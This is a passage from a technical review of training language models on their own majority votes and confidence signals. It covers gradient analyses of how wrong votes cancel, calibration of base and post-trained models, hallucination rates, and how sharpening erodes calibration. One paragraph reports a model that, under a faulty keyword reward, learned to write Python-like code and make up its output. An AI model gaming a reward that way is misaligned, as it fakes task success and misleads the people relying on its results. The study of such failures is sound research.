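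The reply is mostly sound as a defence of accuracy. Collapse is avoidable at the scale of these experiments, and the gains that precede it are real. But early stopping depends on a few hundred questions with known answers, and the methods exist mainly for subjects in which such answers are scarce. Without known answers, one would have to watch for warning signs in the training itself. The sign was clear in Shafayat and colleagues' run, where the reward and the distance from the original model both jumped when accuracy fell. The gradual decline that He and colleagues describe would be much harder to spot, because the reward can rise slowly whether the model is improving or getting worse.

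Small training sets avoid that difficulty but give up much of the ambition. The hope behind these methods is to keep improving models on large amounts of unlabelled material after the supply of checked answers runs out, and a limit somewhere between 128 and 512 problems does not leave much room for that. (The limit may well differ for larger models, which none of these studies tested.)

Neither remedy helps with the questions the model got wrong to begin with. The model trained on 32 wrong majority answers never collapsed and did better on other tests, so its training was a success by the usual standard. But it also came to give the same wrong answer to each of those 32 questions almost every time, so anyone who relied on agreement among its samples would have trusted those answers most.

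## The case that individual mistakes cancel out

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed an explanation for gains like the one He and colleagues saw after training on 32 wrong votes. Each training update covers many questions, so a wrong vote on one has little effect by itself. They argue that the damage depends on whether the errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction, and that errors pushing in unrelated directions mostly cancel, however many there are.

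### One update, many questions

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from question $i$, weighted by the advantages as before. An update follows the sum over all $B$ questions in the batch:

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i$$

A majority vote and an answer key give the same $g_i$ wherever the majority answer is right, so their updates differ only by the errors from questions with a wrong vote:

$$G_{\text{vote}}-G_{\text{key}}=\sum_{i\,:\,\text{vote wrong}}\bigl(g_i^{\text{vote}}-g_i^{\text{key}}\bigr)$$

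One might expect a wrong vote to at least teach the model the wrong answer to that one question. In a single update it hardly does even that. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output for that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. With dozens of other questions in the batch, the others dominate. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's output came from its own gradient:

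| Model | 8 questions per batch | 64 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.81% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.36% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.74% | 0.83% | not measured |

In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the analysed questions. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

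### How errors add up

Take $B$ vectors of typical length $s$, and let $\rho$ be their average alignment, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The length of their sum is

$$\Bigl\|\sum_i v_i\Bigr\|=s\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With $\rho=0$ this is $s\sqrt B$, so a hundred unrelated errors add up to only ten times the length of one. With any positive $\rho$, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Gradients from an answer key share a direction, presumably because habits such as careful algebra help on many questions. So the correct signal outgrows unrelated errors as the batch gets bigger.

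To describe the effect on the update, Wilson and colleagues split it in two:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}}+E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, which acts like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the answer-key update, and only this part changes the direction. Its relative length, $R_\perp=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{key}}\|$, is the misdirection:

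$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong vote, $s_e$ is the typical length of one such question's contribution to $E_\perp$, and $\rho_e$ is the average alignment of those contributions. $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the corresponding length and alignment for the answer-key gradients. As the batch grows, misdirection vanishes if $\rho_e=0$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection instead approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

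For a numerical example, suppose $s_e=s_g$, there is no shrinkage, and $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to the measured value for Qwen3-4B-Base. These are the angles between the majority-vote update and the answer-key update:

| Wrong votes | Alignment of errors, $\rho_e$ | 16 questions per batch | 256 questions | 4,096 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 29° | 14° | 4° |
| 40% | 0.02 | 30° | 24° | 22° |
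| 10% | 0.1 | 16° | 13° | 13° |

In a batch of 16 questions, the number of wrong votes matters much more than how similar the errors are. In a batch of 4,096, a vote that is wrong on 10% of questions in similar ways turns the update three times as far as a vote that is wrong on 40% in unrelated ways. Wilson and colleagues train with batches of 256, where the two votes turn the update about equally far. Their slogan, "error structure, not error rate", is therefore strictly true only for very large batches.

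The idea that individual mistakes cancel out predates this kind of training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and its accuracy stayed above 90%. The random labels roughly cancelled, so their effect was similar to that of training with a smaller batch. Chatterjee (2020) argued in *Coherent Gradients* that gradients which agree across examples reinforce each other, so a network learns correctly labelled examples faster than mislabelled ones.

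### Majority votes against answer keys

Even two answer-key updates differ in direction if they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues needed a fair standard of comparison. They split the questions at random into halves and compared updates across the halves, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Let $X$ be the cosine between a majority-vote update and an answer-key update, $Y$ the cosine between two answer-key updates, and $Z$ the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The corrected cosine,

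$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

estimates how well the two kinds of update would agree if there were unlimited questions. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Two answer-key updates, $Y$ | Vote and answer key, $X$ | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
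| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The corrected cosine is 1 within error on all five models. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the interval rules out angles above about 9 degrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval includes angles up to 23 degrees.

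The errors were also about as unrelated to one another as the theory requires. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between answer-key gradients was 0.022 for questions whose majority answer was correct and 0.0066 for the others. The average for the majority-vote errors was below 0.0005, about the same as for a random reward.

Reward accuracy can stay high even when votes are wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the votes were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the wrong answers were so scattered.

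Wilson and colleagues left questions out of the main comparison when all the trajectories were wrong, because an answer key produces no update for them. A majority vote can still reward one of the wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the main comparison kept 164 of 256 questions. With all 256, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. These extra errors may cancel in a large enough batch, but they misdirect the update from a batch of ordinary size considerably more than the main figures suggest.

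### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose we flip each reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else. A reward of $r$ then becomes, on average,

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon.$$

The advantage subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{key}}$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as long as $G_{\text{key}}$ and points in the same direction.

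Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that followed a rule, which reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. These are the corrected cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the length rule pushed the model slightly away from the answer key's direction. The random figure at 30% is too noisy to have an interval. The other models showed the same contrast.

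Results from full training runs are broadly consistent with the gradient argument. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty rewards. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the reward also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. When the reward instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy only stopped improving early, since a model can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. The initial share of wrong rewards did not predict the outcome. These results extend the gradient argument by showing that a shared error does the most harm if the behaviour it teaches gets in the way of solving the problem.

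Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, also concluded from 58 studies that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. But they note that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and that tolerance varies by model. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of its questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key in which they had replaced some of the answers with the model's own mistakes. The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the error rate, from 1.5 percentage points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. This doesn't refute Wilson and colleagues, because no correct signal remains to outgrow the errors when every answer is wrong, and training went over the same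 questions three times, which repeated each error. But it does show that a model's ordinary mistakes can substantially reduce accuracy under realistic conditions.

Some wrong votes also do more harm than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* compares ways of choosing which votes to correct under a fixed budget, and reports that training avoided collapse only when the corrections went to the votes that distorted the advantages most. But that method selects votes by the size of each error and doesn't account for whether errors share a direction.

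### Rewards for confident answers

Majority votes did better in these tests than rewards for confidence. Wilson and colleagues measured Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues' method of rewarding self-certainty, and a "self-certainty vote" that rewards the answer with the highest combined self-certainty. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosines were:

| Reward | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
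| Majority vote | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.006 |
| Self-certainty vote | 0.975 | 0.955 to 0.984 |
| Intuitor, controlling for response length | 0.969 | 0.955 to 0.971 |
| Intuitor | 0.902 | not given |
| Response length alone | −0.415 | −0.458 to −0.399 |

A majority vote departs from the answer key only on questions where the majority is wrong. A confidence reward favours a certain kind of response on every question, including those the model gets right, so its errors share a direction. Intuitor's errors were about as aligned with one another as the length rule's, yet Intuitor's update stayed far closer to the answer key's. Alignment alone evidently doesn't determine how far an update strays from the answer key's. Judging by the formula for misdirection, the size of the errors matters too.

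Intuitor's results varied considerably by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, its corrected cosine was only 0.54, an angle of 58 degrees, but controlling for length raised it to 0.96, so most of the misdirection came from a preference about length. On the two Llama models, controlling for length lowered the cosine from 0.86 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.76, or about 40 degrees. The difference could come from either the model family or the tuning, because both Llama models were instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not.

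How much any of this affects accuracy is unclear. In Zhao and colleagues' own training runs, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 81.2% on two mathematics benchmarks when trained with Intuitor and 79.0% when trained with an answer key, even though Intuitor's update pointed furthest from the answer key's on this model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 60.0% with Intuitor and 59.1% with a majority vote. The training data and settings differed from those in the gradient measurements, but the comparison suggests that the direction of the first update is a poor predictor of the final result.

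### From one update to a whole run

Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local, meaning that votes and answer keys push the model the same way on average at a given checkpoint. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each reward on identical questions, and the corrected cosine was still 1.000 after 20 steps. But the two models differed at the end of training. Single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with the answer key, but the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the answer key.

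Training on votes mostly made the model give its most common answers more consistently, much as the sharpening account predicts, but sharpening wasn't the only effect. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems, none of which it trained on. After 20 steps, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, nearly three times the rate of change that resampling alone would produce.

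Wilson and colleagues could not fully explain the remaining gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it, so noise within single updates is probably not the main cause. Errors might instead build up across updates. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the answer-key gradients. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this would matter over the hundreds of steps that preceded collapse in other studies.

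The age of the votes also mattered. At step 20, votes from the original model were right almost as often as fresh ones (33% of questions against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the answer-key part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues still trained successfully on votes taken before training, perhaps because a shorter step in roughly the right direction mainly slows learning.

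Another reason for caution is that the full runs used one small Qwen model for 26 steps, and Qwen models often improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. The cosines also describe raw gradients, but the Adam optimizer, which is standard in this kind of training, rescales gradients before updating the parameters.

### Calibration and shared errors

Calibration limits how many of a model's confident answers are wrong. That would be the right thing to know if each question counted separately, as it does in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The paper derives an upper bound on the trained model's error that includes the share of questions whose most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples per question or adding more questions does not reduce this share. For a calibrated model, it equals one minus the model's average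 confidence in its most likely answers.

If Wilson and colleagues are right, we also need to know whether the mistakes resemble each other, which calibration doesn't measure. A well-calibrated model could therefore be riskier to train than a poorly calibrated one. Suppose a model gives all its answers 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but every mistake comes from the same false belief, say that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut restores the original price. A second model also gives 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated slips. The first model is perfectly calibrated, while the second has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3. If the first model's errors are as strongly aligned as in the last row of the numerical example, its majority-vote updates are about as far off as the second model's with 256 questions per batch, and three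 times as far off with 4,096. Training would also strengthen the first model's false belief on questions not used in training.

This is still partly conjecture. In the experiments, the shared errors came from rules about length or keywords that researchers had imposed, while the models' own mistakes in mathematics were scattered. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where misconceptions are widespread, but they did not test this.

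Scattered mistakes cancel across a varied batch, but if training keeps returning to the same questions, it can reinforce the same wrong votes each time. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend fresh and diverse questions. This advice is in tension with the finding that small training sets prevent collapse, because a small set has to repeat its questions.

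## Which models and which outputs are calibrated

The case for reinforcing confident outputs depends on a model's confidence matching its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues showed that it does for lettered options, where the whole answer is a single token. But people usually reinforce outputs that contain several hundred tokens of reasoning followed by an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether calibration extends to free-text answers, and a theory of when to expect it.

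### Confidence in a meaning

For each question, the model received five solved examples and generated 50 responses at temperature 1, which were grouped by the meaning of their answers. For mathematics, a program extracted the final number or expression. For trivia, a second language model judged whether two answers agreed, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer matches the reference.

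A majority vote picks its winner in the same way, so these results are directly relevant to majority-vote rewards. They are much less relevant to rewards based on entropy or self-certainty, which score the wording of the whole output.

The test covers only the most popular answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues think expecting every answer's probability to be calibrated would be too much. The exact formula given earlier for sampling accuracy requires every answer to be calibrated, but the weaker claim that always choosing the favourite can't lower average accuracy requires only the favourite to be. Suppose the favourite has probability $p$ and is right a share $p$ of the time. When it is right, a sampled answer is correct with probability $p$. When it is wrong, the correct answer has probability at most $p$, because no answer is more likely than the favourite. Sampling is therefore right at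 most a share $p$ of the time, so always choosing the favourite does at least as well.

### Why next-token training should calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models become calibrated even though nobody trains them to match their confidence to their accuracy. Their reason is that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple adjustment.

Take a large set of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of $p$, while the favourite is right a share $h$ of the time. Multiply the probability of every phrasing of the favourite by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss per question changes by

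$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\bigl(1-p+p\,e^{\tau}\bigr)-h\,\tau.$$

At $\tau=0$, the slope of this curve is $p-h$. Unless confidence equals accuracy, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss. In Nakkiran and colleagues' example, the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. The best adjustment is then $\tau\approx-0.44$, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. Next-token training should find such an easy improvement. (Majority-vote training makes an adjustment of the same form, but its $\tau$ is always positive, however often the favourite is right.)

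The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer when asked for the capital of France, it has to change its first token, and that token may be "Paris", "It's" or "The". The required change is

$$p'(v)\ \propto\ p(v)\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g(v)\bigr],$$

where $g(v)$ is the probability that the model will end up giving its favourite answer if it writes token $v$ next. With $\tau=-0.44$, a first token that guarantees Paris gets a weight of 0.64, one that rules it out keeps a weight of 1, and one that leaves the chance at 70% gets 0.75. To apply these weights, the model must be able to predict its own answer before it has written it. It does not need to know the correct answer.

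Nakkiran and colleagues prove two parts of this account. The favourite's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and a model that can compute $g$ needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment.

The steps between these results are conjecture. The theory assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, but only a weaker, related claim has been proved. It also assumes that the model would easily learn any adjustment it could easily represent. Finally, it treats the test questions as if they came from the training text. That seems reasonable for trivia and school mathematics, but Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail for TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular misconceptions.

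The theory predicts that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own answers, and researchers can test this without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce the original model's eventual answers immediately after the question. On GSM8K, the models that could do this well were also well calibrated. The large calibration errors came from answers with written reasoning, and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style from one model family, but it supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a survey of calibration errors could.

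### Results for 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The survey covers more than 650 tests of base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's earlier models). Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning.

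Nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so whether size improves calibration seems to depend on the answer format.

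Calibration was much worse elsewhere. These are the errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error (ECE):

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, one sentence | Base, written reasoning | Post-trained, one sentence | Post-trained, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
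| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

When the post-trained models had to answer in a word or phrase, their calibration errors were about 0.95. A model could only have an error that high by being almost certain every time and almost always wrong, which is hard to believe of these models. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers discarded replies that ran too long, and Qwen models often reasoned at length even when told to give only the answer.

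A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first is the base model. The second was trained further on example conversations, with the same next-token loss. The third had that same training, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this, because the argument about easy improvements applies to the next-token loss and not to a loss based on preferences.

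### Answers after written reasoning

The proposed mechanism fails when a model writes out its reasoning, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer before it starts.

Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. The premise of the calibration argument is therefore false for these outputs, but in a direction that favours reinforcement. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the more common one gets 70% of the samples. If that answer is right 70% of the time, always choosing it instead of sampling an answer raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time, the gain is 27 points, and reinforcement entrenches far fewer errors than the model's confidence suggests. This probably explains some of the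 large early gains reported for base models trained on majority votes.

Post-trained models were also underconfident after written reasoning on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on competition problems, where the answer that won the vote was wrong more often than its margin suggested. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 15 percentage points.

The training experiments described so far hardly ever reinforce the short, direct answers of base models, for which the evidence of calibration is strongest. He and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues mainly trained base models on written solutions, while Prabhudesai and colleagues and Jang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. So a developer can't simply cite the calibration of base models as a reason to trust the votes of a model that reasons. Whether such votes are usually right is a separate question, and seems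 to depend on how hard the problems are.

It is also unclear how far the good results extend beyond questions with short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tests models on long scientific answers and notes that Nakkiran and colleagues' analysis left open what happens when each step of an answer depends on the previous steps.

### Stated confidence after post-training

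OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provided an early sign that post-training damages calibration in commercial models. Two of its charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that it was less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the charts are mainly of historical interest.

Post-training may leave a model with better information about its accuracy than its probabilities show. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared two ways of measuring the confidence of post-trained models. One was agreement among ten samples, and the other was a percentage that the model stated along with its answer. They also tried asking for four guesses, each with its own percentage, and kept the guess with the highest. The ECEs for GPT-4 were:

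| Questions | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets, and listing alternatives helped considerably on the two harder ones. However, on SciQ, both Claude models in the study did worse with a single stated percentage than with agreement among samples. Asking ChatGPT to reason before answering didn't improve the calibration of its stated confidence.

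Results on TruthfulQA are poor with any method, although in 2022 Anthropic's largest base model was close to calibrated on the same questions when it chose from lettered options. When GPT-4 wrote open-ended answers, its samples often agreed on a misconception.

This does little to support the argument for reinforcement, because confidence rewards rarely use stated percentages. They use votes and token probabilities, and in these tests agreement among samples, which decides a vote, was usually worse calibrated than stated percentages. P(True), which Jang and colleagues turned into a reward, did no better. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, P(True) had an ECE of 0.164, compared with 0.140 for agreement and 0.068 for a stated percentage.

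Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models stated a confidence with each trivia answer, their ECEs were 0.029 and 0.048, respectively. When confidence was instead measured by agreement with three further samples, the ECEs were 0.064 and 0.144. Agreement was also worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. These figures are again rough, and agreement was at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four possible scores.

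They checked the answer key and found that the automatic marking had scored seven correct answers as wrong across the two models, in one case because the model wrote "Hazell" and the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these raised DeepSeek's accuracy by about four percentage points and Claude's by about three, and made both models look much better calibrated. Other calibration studies should be read with this in mind, because a correct answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence.

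### Token probabilities in recent open models

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses a confidence measure closer to the one used in 2022. The measure is the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted answers add up to 100%. For open questions, the paper uses a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In tests of five post-trained open models on seven tasks, the average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so confidence ranked answers fairly well, but the average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26.

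Those ECEs are worse than they may look. A model that claimed 100% confidence in everything would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which gives a natural standard of comparison. These are the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

| Model | ECE if always certain | Measured ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.778 |
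| Gemma3-4B | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.788 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.747 |
| GLM4-9B | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.826 |

Four of the five models were barely better calibrated than if they had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Their AUROCs show that small differences in confidence, for example between 99% and 99.9%, still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GLM4-9B was much better calibrated, but only on tasks with a fixed list of answers. On trivia, where it judged its own answers, its ECE was 0.315. A model's calibration on one task therefore seems to be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

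Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for most current models. It keeps shifting probability towards any output that scores even slightly above average. The explanation is plausible and agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, but a comparison of five finished models can't confirm it, because the models differ in many other ways.

Studies of reasoning models have reached similar conclusions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training on checked answers makes models excessively confident in wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise holds that rewarding correctness does not by itself produce calibration. This is unsurprising, since such a reward is the same whether the model was 51% or 99% sure of its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning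 Models* (2026) reports that when these models are asked for their confidence as a percentage, the figures they give are too high and fall within a narrow range.

### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

Calibration makes some errors unavoidable for a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model can't work out from anything else it has read. They prove that a calibrated model makes up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays the model produces will be false, even if the data contain no mistakes.

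A statistical estimate known as Good–Turing links the two numbers. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A model that imitates the full range of such facts must give some probability to the missing ones, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from other plausible candidates. The proof also requires that no single fact be too likely.

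*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make anything up, but the paper's theory implies that it can't be calibrated.

This sounds paradoxical because "calibrated" in these proofs describes how well a model's probabilities match the whole distribution of text. A system that mostly writes "I don't know" matches that distribution very badly. But the same system would be perfectly calibrated by the definition used for answers, since it is always certain of the answers it gives and always right. So the theorem does not show that a chatbot must choose between making things up and giving honest confidence figures.

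If a well-calibrated base model is asked for a birthday it has never seen, its samples will scatter over hundreds of dates, each with a probability of around 0.3%. This low confidence correctly indicates that any one date is probably wrong, but a majority vote still rewards whichever date happens to come up most often. Repeated training could then turn an arbitrary guess into a confident answer, much as He and colleagues raised one answer's share of the samples from 7% to 99%.

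### How often leading models guess

Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do. Its benchmark asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

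This is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of holding back. By the start of November 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guess more, though less than they used to. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly. (Those two figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with Gemini's.)

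The rate depends as much on when a model chooses to answer as on its calibration, so a low rate is not enough to show good calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is asked 100 questions, and has 90% confidence in its answers to 50 of them and 30% confidence in the rest.

| Policy | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
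| Answer only above 50% confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The model's probabilities are the same and perfectly calibrated in both rows, but its hallucination rate is 100% in one and 9% in the other. A miscalibrated model that has 99.9% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time will still have a low hallucination rate if it answers only questions it usually gets right.

Accuracy is no better as a guide, because it rewards lucky guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this benchmark, but that ranking doesn't measure how often either model guesses.

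A third score, the net score, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which together with its 11% rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Claude seems to have broader knowledge, while Gemini left questions unanswered much more often. Either could be better calibrated, since none of these scores uses a model's confidence.

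## Whether calibration survives the training

The argument for reinforcing confident outputs relies on calibration to estimate how many mistakes the training will make permanent. But most of the methods described so far use the current model to compute the scores at each training step, so the model's initial calibration is a poor guide to later steps unless training preserves it.

Full sharpening makes a calibrated model overconfident unless its accuracy rises as much as its confidence. If training raises the model's confidence from 75% to 100% on a set of questions without changing its accuracy, the model is still wrong on a quarter of them, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on them rises from 0 to 0.25. Full sharpening also eliminates discrimination. Answers that started at 75% confidence and answers that started at 95% all end at 100%, so the model's confidence no longer shows which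 are more reliable.

Partial sharpening does less damage. In the earlier formula for majority votes, one full update with $\beta=1$ raises a confidence of 75% to 89%, and one of 95% to 98%. Their order stays the same, but both are now too high if accuracy hasn't changed. Training on some questions does improve the answers to others, so calibration could still hold if accuracy rises as fast as confidence.

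### Training on unselected samples

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't have to sharpen it. Sumit and colleagues show this with a standard identity. If the program samples outputs $y$ exactly from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$ and trains on all of them, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\bigr]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

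A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradients from its own samples cancel on average. Suppose a model gives answer A 75% and answer B 25%. The gradient raises the log-odds of A by 0.25 units each time the model samples A and lowers them by 0.75 units each time it samples B. B comes up a third as often but has three times the effect, so the average change is zero.

A reward upsets this balance. If A earns $r_A$ and B earns $r_B$, and A has probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of A is

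$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_A-r_B).$$

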